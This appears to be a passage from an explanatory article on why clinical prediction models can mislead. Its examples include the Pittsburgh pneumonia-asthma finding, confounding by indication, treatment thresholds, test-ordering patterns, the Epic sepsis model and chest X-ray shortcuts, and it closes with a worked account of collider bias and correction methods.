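One factor was early arrival at hospital. A reported 66% of patients with asthma and 53% of the others were admitted within four days of their first symptoms. These percentages exaggerate the gap because they count patients with no recorded date as late arrivals. The reported odds ratio of 1.46 implies that the figures were closer to 83% and 77% among patients with a known date. The median delay was two days in both groups. Adjusting for early arrival raised the odds ratio for asthma from 0.51 to 0.64, though some of that change may have come from leaving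 out the 437 patients without a date.

The other was inhaled steroids, which 53% of patients with asthma and 4.5% of those without it had been using regularly. Adjusting for steroid use gave an odds ratio of 0.63. Among patients with asthma, 7.4% of steroid users had a severe outcome, compared with 15.4% of non-users. The few steroid users without asthma showed no benefit.

With both variables in the model, the odds ratio rose to 0.73 (interval 0.45 to 1.17). In a model with more variables, it was 0.62 (interval 0.36 to 1.05). Myles and colleagues conclude that steroids and earlier admission "explained" the association, because it was no longer statistically significant. The estimates support a weaker conclusion. On the logarithmic scale that these models use, nearly half of the original association remained in the smaller model and about 70% in the larger one, and the intervals include 1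 partly because they are wide.

The evidence for inhaled steroids is also inconsistent. Their odds ratio was 0.34 in the larger model but 0.72 in the smaller one, where chance could account for it. Terraneo and colleagues found that long-term use made no difference to outcomes in patients with asthma. *Relationship between the Use of Inhaled Steroids for Chronic Respiratory Diseases* (2013) followed 473 people with pneumonia and asthma or another chronic lung disease, 109 of whom used inhaled steroids regularly. Regular use was not associated with intensive care admission or death, either overall or among those with asthma. These two studies are closer to the Pittsburgh data than the pandemic study because all their patients had pneumonia. In the pandemic study, which covered UK hospitals, only about 17% of patients had pneumonia, and half of all patients were 26 or younger.

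Earlier arrival, which was part of the doctors' explanation, remains plausible for the patients in the Pittsburgh database. Like intensive care, it would be a mediator, because having asthma leads people to notice trouble with their breathing and seek help. Sending them home would remove only some of that advantage, since they would still have come in early.

### Milder pneumonia and mistaken diagnoses

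Doctors may have admitted people with asthma when their pneumonia was milder than other patients'. This possibility is a more serious challenge to the doctors' explanation, because the lower death rate among people with asthma would then come largely from who was admitted rather than from better care.

Terraneo and colleagues provide some support for the idea that patients with asthma did better because hospitals had a lower threshold for admitting them. Their patients with asthma had lower scores on two standard scales of pneumonia severity. Both scales count age, and these patients were younger, but their lungs were also transferring oxygen to the blood better. In the study by Myles and colleagues, however, patients with asthma more often arrived in severe respiratory distress (68% against 35%) and needed oxygen (36% against 26%). Myles and colleagues concluded that a lower threshold for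 admission probably did not explain the better outcomes.

That conclusion is open to doubt, because an asthma attack also causes breathlessness and low oxygen, and doctors can often reverse it within days. A patient having an attack could look very ill on arrival and still have a better outlook than someone whose lungs were filling with infected fluid. Signs less related to the airways don't resolve this doubt, because patients with asthma were less likely to arrive with altered consciousness (4.4% versus 7.6%) but more likely to arrive with severe dehydration or shock (15.3% versus 10.8%).

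Another possible explanation is that some patients in the Pittsburgh database had asthma attacks that hospitals recorded as pneumonia, because the two illnesses overlap. Ambrosino and colleagues identified pneumonia by the main diagnosis code on the hospital record. An asthma attack set off by a virus can cause cough, fever and breathlessness, which a doctor might reasonably record as pneumonia. Myles and colleagues list treatable attacks as a possible explanation for the influenza pattern, and one of their results fits it. Steroids given by mouth or vein were associated with much lower odds of severe outcomes in patients with asthma (odds ratio 0.36) and much higher odds in patients without it (3.53). Doctors may have been giving steroids to the first group for asthma attacks and to the second as a last resort. None of these studies checked the diagnoses in the Pittsburgh database, so the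 size of any such error is unknown.

### Age, smoking and the records themselves

Age is a weak explanation for the lower death rate among pneumonia patients with asthma. In the UK hospitals, the odds ratio barely changed after adjusting for age (0.49) or for other diseases (0.51). The Pittsburgh models included age and many chronic illnesses, and they still linked asthma to a lower risk of death.

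Smoking is harder to rule out because it is not among the 46 variables. In the Spanish study, 15% of patients with asthma smoked, compared with 25% of the others. If the patients in the Pittsburgh database differed in the same way, some of asthma's apparent benefit could have come from healthier lungs and hearts. But Zein and Erzurum excluded current and former smokers and still found a strong association, so smoking is unlikely to explain all of the apparent benefit.

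Their results also linked asthma to fewer deaths from urinary and skin infections, which prompt treatment of breathing problems would not obviously prevent, so there may be another explanation. Zein, Love and Erzurum (2017) propose in *Asthma is associated with a lower risk of sepsis and sepsis-related mortality* that the overactive immune responses of asthma help the body clear bacteria. Their evidence comes mainly from mouse experiments and small patient studies. *Patterns of systemic and local inflammation in patients with asthma*, a 2019 UK study of influenza patients, found lower blood levels of several inflammatory proteins in those with asthma, but milder illness could produce the same result.

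Errors in the records could also make asthma look protective across all infections. Staff can't ask an unconscious patient about asthma, and they may never write down a mild chronic condition when treating a dying patient. In the Pittsburgh data, an unrecorded history of asthma counted as no asthma. If such gaps were more common among patients who died, some deaths of people with asthma would have been counted in the group without it.

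### Records that could separate the explanations

Most of these explanations could be tested with information that the Pittsburgh database lacked or that the team did not include among its variables.

| Explanation | Records needed | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| More intensive care | Treatments, with times, and severity before treatment | Equally ill patients with asthma get more care, and the gap in deaths shrinks when care is the same |
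| Earlier arrival | Date of first symptoms | The gap shrinks among patients who arrived equally soon |
| Milder pneumonia | Severity on arrival, including patients sent home | Doctors admit people with asthma at a lower level of severity |
| Asthma attacks recorded as pneumonia | X-rays reread by someone unaware of the asthma | The gap shrinks among patients with confirmed pneumonia |
| Inhaled steroids | Prescriptions before the illness | Among patients with asthma, only steroid users do better |
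| Smoking or other disease | Smoking history and full medical history | The gap shrinks among patients with similar histories |
| Gaps in the records | Asthma diagnoses made before the illness | The gap shrinks when earlier diagnoses replace the hospital's own |

Several explanations could be true at once, and how much each contributes may vary by country and decade. The doctors' account plausibly describes practice in the 1980s, and there is good evidence that patients with asthma are treated differently. But no published data from the 78 hospitals that treated these patients show that they usually went straight to intensive care, and later studies don't consistently support that claim.

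### What hospital records cannot show about home treatment

The model would have been unsafe to use even if the cause was uncertain. Ambrosino and colleagues had already warned in 1995 about the assumption that patients at very low risk in hospital would do no worse at home. They therefore labelled the model's two predictions "low risk" and "high risk" of death in hospital, although the purpose was to choose between home treatment and admission. They also warned that death was only one outcome, and that low-risk patients might recover more slowly or have other complications.

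The assumption could be wrong if the doctors' explanation is true, and also under several of the rival explanations. For example, patients with treatable asthma attacks might do well in hospital because nurses could give them oxygen and steroids overnight. If doctors admitted people with asthma for milder pneumonia, some of them might have been safe at home, but the hospital death rate would not show which ones.

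Ambrosino and colleagues planned to test their chosen model on a study that included people treated at home. Such data help but are not enough on their own, because doctors decide who goes home. The patients with asthma whom doctors send home probably have the mildest pneumonia, so their survival is weak evidence of how the rest would fare at home. A useful comparison would need patients with similar asthma and similar pneumonia, some treated in hospital and some at home, and a record of what happened to both groups after they left the doctor's care. The 1995 data counted anyone who survived to discharge as alive, even if they died at home a week later.

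## Other models that learned how care is given and recorded

The asthma pattern is one of many cases in which a model fitted to patient records learned hospital practices as well as the biology of disease. A record may show that a doctor prescribed a drug, that someone ordered a blood test at four in the morning, or that a radiographer brought a portable X-ray machine to the bed. Each of these acts reflects what staff knew or suspected about the patient, including things nobody wrote down. Such acts often predict outcomes well, so a model trained to predict accurately will use them.

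### Treatment as a sign of danger

The Pittsburgh models had no information about treatment, so patients who may have received better care appeared to be at low risk. Including treatment in a model can produce the opposite error, making treated patients appear to be at higher risk. In the PREDICT model from New Zealand, changing a 75-year-old woman's medication entry from "yes" to "no" lowered her estimated risk from 15% to 11%.

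The likely cause is confounding by indication, in which the reasons for prescribing the drug raise the predicted risk by more than the drug lowers it. The woman's systolic pressure of 120 makes the error worse, because it may be the result of the medication, but the model compares her with women who have that pressure without it. If the drug lowers the risk by a quarter (an invented figure) and 15% is correct for her while she takes it, stopping would raise her risk to 20%.

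A developer might try to avoid the problem by fitting the model only to people who don't take the drug. Van Geloven and colleagues expect that such a model would again put the woman's risk at around 11%, because the untreated people are still the relatively healthy ones. Removing everyone who starts the drug later would also introduce immortal time bias. People who have a heart attack early have little time to start the drug, so they stay in the untreated group, while many who stay healthy long enough to start it are removed.

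Models fitted only to treated patients have a similar weakness. Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO) uses a machine to do the work of failing lungs or a failing heart. Van Geloven and colleagues cite a review of 58 studies that developed models to predict how ECMO patients would fare. All 58 used only patients who had received ECMO, although 11 stated that they mainly aimed to help doctors decide whom to start on it. Doctors had already chosen these patients as suitable, so their outcomes may not apply to patients whom doctors turned down. None of these examples includes a patient who came to harm, and Van Geloven and colleagues infer the danger from how developers built the models.

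### Round-number thresholds

Treatment can affect the patterns in clinical data even when the data don't record it. The risk from a failing organ should rise smoothly as a blood test result worsens, but doctors often act when the result passes a round number. *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* (Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues, 2025) looked for signs of these thresholds in death rates.

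Suppose that 20% of untreated patients die when a test reads 3, 30% when it reads 5 and 36% when it reads 7, and that treatment halves each of these risks. If doctors treat only patients with readings of 5 or more, and treat all of them, the death rate drops from almost 30% just below 5 to 15% at 5. If they follow the threshold loosely, treating 10% of patients at 3, half at 5 and 90% at 7, the death rates are 19%, 22.5% and 19.8%, so the sickest patients appear safer than those in the middle. Lengerich and colleagues produced both patterns in simulations that combined four kinds of treatment benefit with strict or loose use of a threshold.

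They then looked for the same shapes in real data, using the pneumonia records from 78 hospitals that the Pittsburgh team had used and three versions of MIMIC, a database of intensive care patients at a Boston hospital. The MIMIC versions had 24,509, 27,349 and 76,540 hospital stays. The researchers fitted additive models, as in the 2015 reanalysis, and built each variable's curve from decision trees because trees can reproduce sudden jumps. They applied two tests to each curve.

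- To find a jump, they replaced the curve around a possible threshold with a straight line and compared how well the two versions fitted the patients' outcomes. The test statistic is log P(Y | X, f) − log P(Y | X, f̃), where Y stands for the outcomes, X for the patients' data, f for the original curve and f̃ for the straightened one. A large positive value favours a real jump.
- To find a reversal, they looked for points where the slope changed sign. They kept only peaks, where risk rises and then falls, because a valley usually marks the healthy range of a test.

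They refitted the models on 100 random resamples of the data to see which features were stable.

In the pneumonia records, a history of asthma was associated with 20% lower odds of death, chronic lung disease with 18% lower odds, and chest pain with more than 30% lower odds. These figures quantify the pattern from the earlier reanalysis. The odds ratio for asthma, about 0.8, is much closer to 1 than the 0.41 that Zein and Erzurum found in later hospital data, so a fairly modest difference in care or case severity could account for it.

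Creatinine is a waste product that builds up in the blood as kidney function worsens. APACHE II, a standard score for intensive care patients, assigns a higher risk to higher creatinine. In the newest MIMIC data, however, the risk of death was highest at 3 to 5 mg/dL and then fell sharply. Patients with severely raised creatinine even had a lower estimated risk than those with healthy levels. The use of continuous dialysis, in which a machine filters the blood around the clock, rose steeply at 3 mg/dL and again at 6 mg/dL. Lengerich and colleagues conclude that dialysis and closer monitoring had lowered the risk of the sickest patients, and that patients with lower creatinine might benefit from the same care.

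The conclusion about the past is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. Dialysis became more common at a creatinine of 3 mg/dL, where risk was near its peak, so the two curves don't match closely. Many patients with very high creatinine have long-standing kidney failure and were on regular dialysis before they fell ill. They may be more stable than patients whose kidneys have just begun to fail, even if those patients have lower creatinine. The suggestion about wider use of dialysis has even weaker support. The STARRT-AKI trial (2020) randomly assigned about 3,000 critically ill patients with acute kidney injury to start dialysis earlier or later, and found no difference in deaths at 90 days.

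Sodium followed a similar pattern in all three versions of MIMIC. Risk rose as sodium climbed above the healthy range of 135 to 145 mEq/L, as doctors would expect, but began to fall at 150, where staff gave more water and electrolytes. Patients above 155 had a lower estimated risk than patients at 145. Odd jumps in risk at ages 50, 55 and 60 became smoother over the years, though one at 80 remained.

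Lengerich and colleagues warn that a hospital using such a model could divert treatment from the patients who need it most. They simulated how thresholds distort risk curves and inferred that some patients had died because they were not treated earlier, but they did not follow anyone whose care had changed because of a model. They call for prospective studies to test whether the thresholds cause the deaths, and note that some jumps in the curves may occur because few patients fall in that part of the range.

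### When somebody orders a test

A blood test result exists only because someone ordered the test. In *Biases in electronic health record data due to processes within the healthcare system*, Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018) measured how strongly the order itself is associated with survival. They used the records of 669,452 patients seen at two Boston hospitals over one year and checked whether each was still alive three years after that year ended.

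For each of 272 common laboratory tests, the researchers randomly chose one result from every patient who had taken it. They compared models that predicted survival from the result with models that used the test's timing, meaning the hour and day it was ordered and the time since any previous test of the same type. All the models also included age, sex and race. The result or the timing improved the predictions for 174 tests, and the timing predicted survival better than the result in 118 of these (68%).

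The white blood cell count shows why. A high or low count can be a sign of infection, leukaemia or other serious illness, and patients with a normal count did better overall. But only 85.4% of patients with a normal count at 4 am survived, compared with 93.0% of those with a low count at 4 pm and 91.4% of those with a high count at 4 pm. Doctors rarely order the test at 4 am unless a patient is in hospital and unwell. Similarly, 78.9% of patients with a normal count less than a day after their previous test survived, compared with more than 95% of those with an abnormal count after a gap of at least a year.

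For 233 of the 272 tests, just having the test on record was also associated with survival, usually with lower survival. Twenty-two tests were associated with higher survival, including cholesterol and prostate tests, which doctors at the two hospitals typically ordered at routine check-ups. A model could therefore associate a cholesterol test with a longer life because healthy people go to check-ups.

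Agniel and colleagues examined each laboratory test separately, so their comparison doesn't show that timing would matter as much in a model that also had diagnoses and vital signs. Whether the patient was in hospital or at a clinic explained some, but not all, of the effect of the hour. They studied predictions and did not look for harm, but harm could arise if a hospital moved its routine blood tests from early morning to midday. A model that relied on the hour would then give different predictions for patients whose health had not changed.

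The same habits can mislead researchers who study the body. *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine*, a review of research on daily biological rhythms, describes a 24-hour cycle in the blood sugar of critically ill patients. Researchers first attributed the cycle to the body clock, but later work showed it came at least partly from staff testing sicker patients more often.

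Researchers sometimes try to improve their data by keeping only patients with many laboratory results, but this favours sicker patients. Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) found in *Hidden in plain sight* that, among 10,000 patients who had received anaesthesia, those in the fourth class of a standard scale of ill health had results on five times as many days as those in the healthiest class.

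### Sepsis alerts and clinicians' suspicions

Sepsis occurs when the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Early treatment saves lives, so hospitals want software that detects sepsis before staff do. One of the most widely used programs comes from Epic, a company that supplies hospital record systems. The program's first version, released in 2018, gave each patient a score from 0 to 100 every 20 minutes and used antibiotics as one of its inputs. Doctors give antibiotics when they suspect an infection, so a score could be high just because a doctor had already started treatment.

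Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested for this in 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 3,766 of which involved sepsis. They took each patient's highest score up to a cut-off time and varied the cut-off. The earliest cut-off was the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture (a test for bacteria in the blood) or a lactate test, any of which suggests staff suspected sepsis.

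| Scores counted | AUC | Flagged patients who developed sepsis | Sepsis cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Before the first sign that staff suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

In 85% of the stays with sepsis, staff had placed at least one of the orders before the patient met the criteria, so counting every score up to that point gives the model credit for much that doctors already knew. Blood cultures made the largest difference of any single order. When the researchers counted only scores from before the first culture, the AUC was 0.53, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* quotes Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, as suspecting that some of the model's data "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician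 suspicion".

The fall from 0.62 to 0.47 is only partly evidence that the model was copying clinicians, because there is less information of any kind early in a stay. Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without any orders. Its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. That drop of 0.09, against 0.15 for Epic's model, suggests that more than half of Epic's drop could have come from having less data. Using the highest score may also have lowered both models' AUCs, because patients with sepsis usually met the criteria within hours, while those without it stayed for a median of 86 hours and often had many more chances to produce a high score.

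Other hospitals also found that the warnings came late. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model in 2 county emergency departments* covered 145,885 visits in 2023. The alerts detected 14.7% of sepsis cases within a six-hour window, and the median warning time was zero minutes.

In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which hospitals adjust to their own past records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) covered 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems. The new version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. The new version's range fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90, when the researchers excluded scores from after the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture.

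The new version is clearly better at ranking patients, but the study's definition of sepsis makes it hard to judge how much the model relies on clinicians' decisions. A case counted only if staff had taken a culture and given at least two doses of antibiotics. The model could therefore score well by predicting which patients doctors would treat for infection, and sepsis that nobody recognised would not count as a miss. Staff could also see the alerts, which may have prompted some of the cultures and antibiotics that defined a case. Wong and colleagues acknowledge both problems, though they found that the recorded rate of sepsis did not change noticeably after the new version was introduced.

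Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, removed the second problem by running the new version without showing clinicians its scores. Across 198,494 visits its AUC was 0.89 by the same definition of sepsis, and it did not fall when they counted only scores from before the first culture or antibiotic order. They conclude that performance did not significantly worsen before clinicians recognised sepsis. But the AUC was 0.75 for scores from before the first lactate order, which fits that conclusion poorly. A measure of the model's precision rose with the lactate cut-off, which suggests that the cut-off also changed the mix of patients compared.

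A model's measured performance also depends on how researchers count its scores. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) obtained an AUC of 0.86 for the new version when they used each patient's highest score before sepsis, but 0.62 when they judged every score separately, which is closer to what a nurse sees during a shift.

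None of these evaluations measured whether the alerts harmed anyone. Kamran and colleagues infer that false alarms could tire staff, lead to needless antibiotics and draw attention away from patients the model missed. There is a little evidence of benefit. Dutta and colleagues cite a before-and-after study in which the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital fell by 44% after a hospital introduced alerts based on the Epic model. They consider the study open to serious bias, partly because staff watching for sepsis record more mild cases, which lowers the death rate even if no more patients survive.

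### X-rays that reveal the hospital

Images carry traces of where and how staff took them. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) studied 158,323 chest X-rays from three American institutions. About 34% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of those from the National Institutes of Health. A neural network could tell X-rays from these two institutions apart with more than 99.9% accuracy.

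A model that identified the hospital and ignored the lungs would therefore do well on a mixture of these images. Zech and colleagues found that ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.86. A network trained to find pneumonia in images from both hospitals reached 0.93 on new images from those hospitals, but only 0.82 on images from Indiana University, where knowing the hospital was no help. Since 0.82 is far better than guessing, the network had learned something about pneumonia, but less than its score on images from the original hospitals suggested. The researchers observed this drop in performance, but any harm to patients is an inference because no hospital was using the network.

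The problem returned during the pandemic, when many developers trained models on X-rays of COVID-19 patients from one source and X-rays of other people from another. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) found that such models relied on features unrelated to the disease and lost much of their accuracy at new hospitals.

### Larger models trained on health records

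Newer models take in a patient's whole history and predict many illnesses at once. *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* (2025) describes Delphi-2M, which adapts the design of a language model to predict the next diagnosis instead of the next word. Its developers trained it on records covering more than 1,000 diseases from 402,799 participants in UK Biobank, a long-running study of British volunteers. For most diseases, it predicted future rates at least as well as established single-disease models, and it was only slightly less accurate on Danish records.

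The paper also reports that the model learned biases from its training data. The Danish result does not rule these out, because some of them could be common to both countries. Agniel and colleagues point out, for example, that a record shows when diabetes was diagnosed, and the disease may have begun years earlier. A model trained on sequences of diagnoses learns when doctors in a health system find diseases, and it could perform well in another country where doctors find them in much the same order. This would matter little to a planner forecasting the number of diagnoses, but more to a researcher using the model to study which disease leads to another.

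*Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* (2026) describes a model built from cancer patients' blood tests and lists the biases in its data. Staff test patients more often as the disease gets worse, and they often order tests because they suspect a complication. The patients came from a university hospital that treats unusually complex cases. Patients who lived longer contributed more results, so the developers capped the number of test sequences from each patient to reduce this bias. Staff rarely measure all 39 substances at once, so the developers used a separate model to fill in missing results. Some information about which tests staff had ordered still reached the main model, and the developers ran control analyses to measure how much it contributed.

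Language models that read doctors' notes could make this harder to control. Dutta and colleagues expect such models to improve sepsis prediction because they can extract information, such as a suspicion of infection, that is missing from tables of vital signs and test results. A note that mentions possible sepsis predicts sepsis very well, but the doctor who wrote it would learn nothing new from an alert based on it.

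## Collider bias: associations created by who is studied

Two unrelated diseases can appear associated in hospital records. The American physician and statistician Joseph Berkson (1946), in *Limitations of the application of fourfold table analysis to hospital data*, traced the problem to the order of events. A laboratory researcher divides healthy animals into two groups, treats one group and observes the results, but a researcher using hospital records forms the groups after the diseases have developed and some of the people with them have gone to hospital. Both produce the same kind of table of four numbers, but the hospital table may need a different interpretation.

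Berkson's example, which the online reference Catalog of Bias summarises, was a study of whether gallbladder disease might cause diabetes. In an invented population, 4% of people have gallbladder disease, whether or not they have diabetes. Each year, gallbladder disease puts 20% of those who have it in hospital, and diabetes puts 5% there. If these risks are independent, someone with both diseases has a 24% chance of admission (1 − 0.80 × 0.95). Of 10,000 people with diabetes, the hospital admits 96 of the 400 who also have gallbladder disease and 480 of the 9,600 who don't. Gallbladder disease therefore affects 16.7% of the hospital's diabetic patients, about four times the 4% rate among all people with diabetes.

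For comparison, the researcher picks patients with broken legs, half of whom need a hospital bed for the fracture. By the same arithmetic, the hospital admits 240 of every 400 who have gallbladder disease and 4,800 of every 9,600 who don't, so 4.8% of those admitted have it. The odds ratio between gallbladder disease and diabetes is 4 in the hospital and 1 outside it.

Autopsy records have the same weakness. *Observations by a statistical watchdog*, a statistician's recollections, describes a professor's claim, based on autopsies, that people with arteriosclerosis had cancer less often. In the late 1950s, the statistician and the physician Willem van der Linden used a small numerical example to show that differences in death rates could produce this pattern even if the two diseases were unrelated among the living.

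### How it differs from confounding and from an unrepresentative sample

The distortion in Berkson's hospital is collider bias, as in the skiing example. Admission is a collider because both diseases put people in hospital. Selection can also depend on a cause of the exposure and a cause of the outcome, rather than on the exposure and outcome themselves. Epidemiologists call this M-bias because its diagram is shaped like an M.

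Collecting data on everyone would remove collider bias, because selection or adjustment creates it. Confounding would remain, because a confounder links exposure and outcome in the whole population.

Griffith and colleagues also distinguish collider bias from the more familiar problem of an unrepresentative sample. If a drug works better in old people and a trial enrols only people over 70, the result may be too optimistic for a 40-year-old, but it is correct for the people who took part. Collider bias can make an estimate wrong even for the people in the sample. In Berkson's hospital example, gallbladder disease was associated with diabetes among the patients, even though it had not caused diabetes in any of them.

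### Who takes a test

Suppose that 20% of a population of 100,000 smoke, and that a virus infects 5% of smokers and 5% of non-smokers. Half of the infected people in each group get tested. Some uninfected people also get tested because they have a cough. Smokers cough more, so 6% of uninfected smokers get tested, compared with 2% of uninfected non-smokers.

| | Infected | Not infected | Positive tests | Negative tests | Share of tests positive |
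|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smokers | 1,000 | 19,000 | 500 | 1,140 | 30.5% |
| Non-smokers | 4,000 | 76,000 | 2,000 | 1,520 | 56.8% |

Among people who took a test, the odds ratio for infection in smokers is (500 × 1,520) / (1,140 × 2,000), or 0.33. Smoking seems to cut the odds of infection by two thirds, although it has no effect. Many smokers took the test because of a smoker's cough, while non-smokers who took it were more likely to have the virus. Comparing only people with a cough would not solve the problem, because smoking and infection both cause coughing, which makes coughing a collider too.

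The distortion is entirely among the people who tested negative, 43% of whom smoke. Smokers make up 500 of the 2,500 positive cases, or 20%, the same as in the population. A researcher who compared positive cases with the general population would therefore find no association. Researchers studying smoking and COVID-19 compared positive cases both with people who tested negative and with the general population. The comparison with the population is reliable only if infected smokers are as likely to take a test as infected non-smokers. If only 40% of infected smokers took one, smokers would make up 16.7% of positive cases and would seem to be at lower risk.

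Like other spurious associations, this one can still help with prediction. Griffith and colleagues expect a model built on tests in London to also work in north-east England if the same factors lead people there to take a test. The model would fail at predicting infection in the whole population.

### The general formula

The size of the distortion depends on four chances of selection. Let s₁₁ be the chance that an exposed person with the outcome enters the data, s₁₀ the chance for an exposed person without it, s₀₁ the chance for an unexposed person with it, and s₀₀ the chance for an unexposed person without it. If N₁₁, N₁₀, N₀₁ and N₀₀ are the numbers of such people in the population, the true odds ratio is

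OR(true) = (N₁₁ × N₀₀) / (N₁₀ × N₀₁)

Selection multiplies each number by its own chance, so the expected odds ratio in the data is

OR(selected) = (s₁₁N₁₁ × s₀₀N₀₀) / (s₁₀N₁₀ × s₀₁N₀₁) = OR(true) × (s₁₁ × s₀₀) / (s₁₀ × s₀₁)

In the testing example the last fraction is (0.50 × 0.02) / (0.06 × 0.50), which is 0.33.

The bias vanishes when the fraction equals 1, which happens if selection depends only on the exposure or only on the outcome. Case-control studies rely on selection that depends only on the outcome. Researchers select many people with a disease and few without it, which doesn't bias the odds ratio as long as the exposure doesn't affect who is selected. The fraction also equals 1 if the exposure multiplies the chance of selection by the same amount in people with and without the outcome. In the example, smoking triples an uninfected person's chance of taking a test. For the bias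 to vanish, it would also have to triple an infected person's chance, from 50% to 150%, which is impossible.

The epidemiologist David Sackett reported a test on real people in *Bias in Analytic Research* (1979). He and his colleagues used household interviews with random samples of the population about their illnesses and any recent hospital stays. One comparison involved respiratory disease and diseases of the bones and organs of movement.

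| | Everyone interviewed | In hospital in the past six months | Share in hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both diseases | 17 | 5 | 29% |
| Respiratory disease only | 207 | 15 | 7% |
| Bone or movement disease only | 184 | 18 | 10% |
| Neither | 2,376 | 219 | 9% |

The odds ratio between the two diseases was 1.06 among everyone and 4.06 among people who had been in hospital. The second figure is very uncertain because only five hospital patients had both diseases; a standard calculation gives a 95% interval of about 1.3 to 12. The pattern also differs from Berkson's result, which *An analysis of Berkson's bias in case-control studies* attributes to the way separate admission rates combine. Here, having one disease barely changed the chance of a hospital stay, so combining the separate chances could not explain why 29% of people with both diseases had one. If that figure is not due to chance,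 something about having both diseases made a hospital stay more likely, perhaps because doctors were more cautious.

### Three routes into COVID-19 data

Early in the pandemic, researchers had records mainly of people who had gone to hospital, taken a test or volunteered for a study. Griffith and colleagues explain how each of these ways of entering the records could produce collider bias.

**Hospital admission.** Berkson's argument implies that, among hospital patients, other causes of admission will tend to be less common in those with COVID-19 than in those without it, unless the causes interact.

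**Testing.** Griffith and colleagues simplify British policy up to late April 2020 by supposing that only front-line health workers and people ill enough to need hospital care could get a test. The only people with mild symptoms in the data are then health workers. As a result, health workers would seem to get milder disease than others, even if their heavy exposure to the virus made them sicker on average.

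A related problem, called index event bias, affects studies of serious illness that include only infected people. Within this group, anything that raises the risk of infection becomes associated with the other causes of infection. If some of those causes also make the disease worse, a risk factor for catching the virus can appear to protect against dying of it.

**Volunteering.** People who join studies tend to be better educated and more health-conscious than average, and less likely to smoke. Researchers used data from a symptom-tracking app to study whether ACE inhibitors, a type of blood pressure drug, made people more susceptible to COVID-19. In an early, smaller dataset, the odds ratio for reporting the disease was above 4 among people on the drugs, but it later fell to about 2. Among app users who had taken a test, the association disappeared or reversed slightly. The researchers calculated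 that selection alone could explain the association. People on these drugs often have heart disease or diabetes, so they might have been more worried about the virus and more likely to use the app. People with symptoms might also have been more likely to report.

Griffith and colleagues then looked at testing in UK Biobank, which also has records for participants who never took a test. Only 1,410 of the 486,967 participants had test data at the time. The researchers checked 2,556 characteristics and found that 811 (32%) were associated with having taken a test, using a threshold at which about 5% of such findings should be false. These included frailty, medication, air pollution, income, diet, psychological measures and genetic markers of ancestry.

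This is good evidence that tested participants differed from the rest, but it doesn't show that 811 associations with COVID-19 are wrong. By the formula, a characteristic causes bias only if it changes the chance of being tested by a different proportion in infected people than in uninfected people. Because doctors tested people who were ill, anything that really raises the risk of severe COVID-19 would also appear on the list.

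### Weighting, bounds and sensitivity analysis

The best remedy is to sample the population at random, and Griffith and colleagues call for more surveys that do this. Methods for correcting the bias in a nonrandom sample all require information or assumptions from outside the sample.

**Weighting.** A researcher can count each person in the data as several people, to stand for similar people who are missing. In the testing example, uninfected non-smokers had a 2% chance of taking a test, so each one tested represents 50 people. Each tested uninfected smoker represents about 17, and each tested infected person two. With these weights, the sample matches the population and the odds ratio returns to 1.

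Those weights depend on infection, and nobody knows how many of the people who never took a test had the virus. Weighting by smoking alone would not help, because it would change how much smokers count relative to non-smokers, but 30.5% of smokers' tests and 56.8% of non-smokers' tests would still be positive. Weighting works if researchers have recorded, for everyone, what determined who took a test, such as symptoms, and have modelled it correctly. UK Biobank lacked data on symptoms. Every kind of person must also have had some chance of being in the sample. If a country tests only people who feel ill, weighting cannot make its data represent people who feel well.

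**Bounds.** When researchers have no data on the people left out, they can calculate how large the bias could be. Banack, Mayeda and colleagues (2024), in *Collider stratification bias II*, explain a formula by Louisa Smith and Tyler VanderWeele for a hidden factor that affects both selection and the outcome:

Bound = [Y₁ × S₁ / (Y₁ + S₁ − 1)] × [Y₀ × S₀ / (Y₀ + S₀ − 1)]

Y₁ and Y₀ are risk ratios for the hidden factor's association with the outcome in exposed and unexposed people, and S₁ and S₀ are the corresponding ratios for selection. If all four are 2, collider bias can change the risk ratio by a factor of at most 1.8. The limit is 3.2 if all four are 3, and 5.2 if all four are 4. If the factor is unrelated to the outcome or to selection, the limit is 1 and there is no bias.

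The formula can also be used in reverse to find how large the four ratios must be to produce a given bias. If all four were equal, each would have to be at least 2.2 for selection to make a harmless exposure appear to halve the risk. This figure, called an E-value, describes the worst case, and a real factor of that strength would usually cause less bias. The bound is also only as accurate as the researcher's guess about the hidden factor. M-bias is usually smaller. Banack and colleagues cite estimates that it is typically below 5%, though it can reach 10% to 25% when the variables are common or when they interact.

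Griffith and colleagues tried many combinations of selection chances for a case resembling an early French report on smoking. They assumed that smoking had no effect on infection, yet 40% of the combinations produced an odds ratio above 2 or below 0.5. That percentage depends on which combinations they chose to try, so it is not the probability that the French result was false. They also set the effect of smoking on selection at 22 percentage points, the gap between 27% smokers in the population and 5% in the sample. This input is doubtful because the formula requires the difference between a smoker's and a non-smoker's chance of selection, not the difference between two shares of smokers. The exercise shows that selection can produce large associations, but it gives little idea of how likely selection was to have produced the one in the French report.

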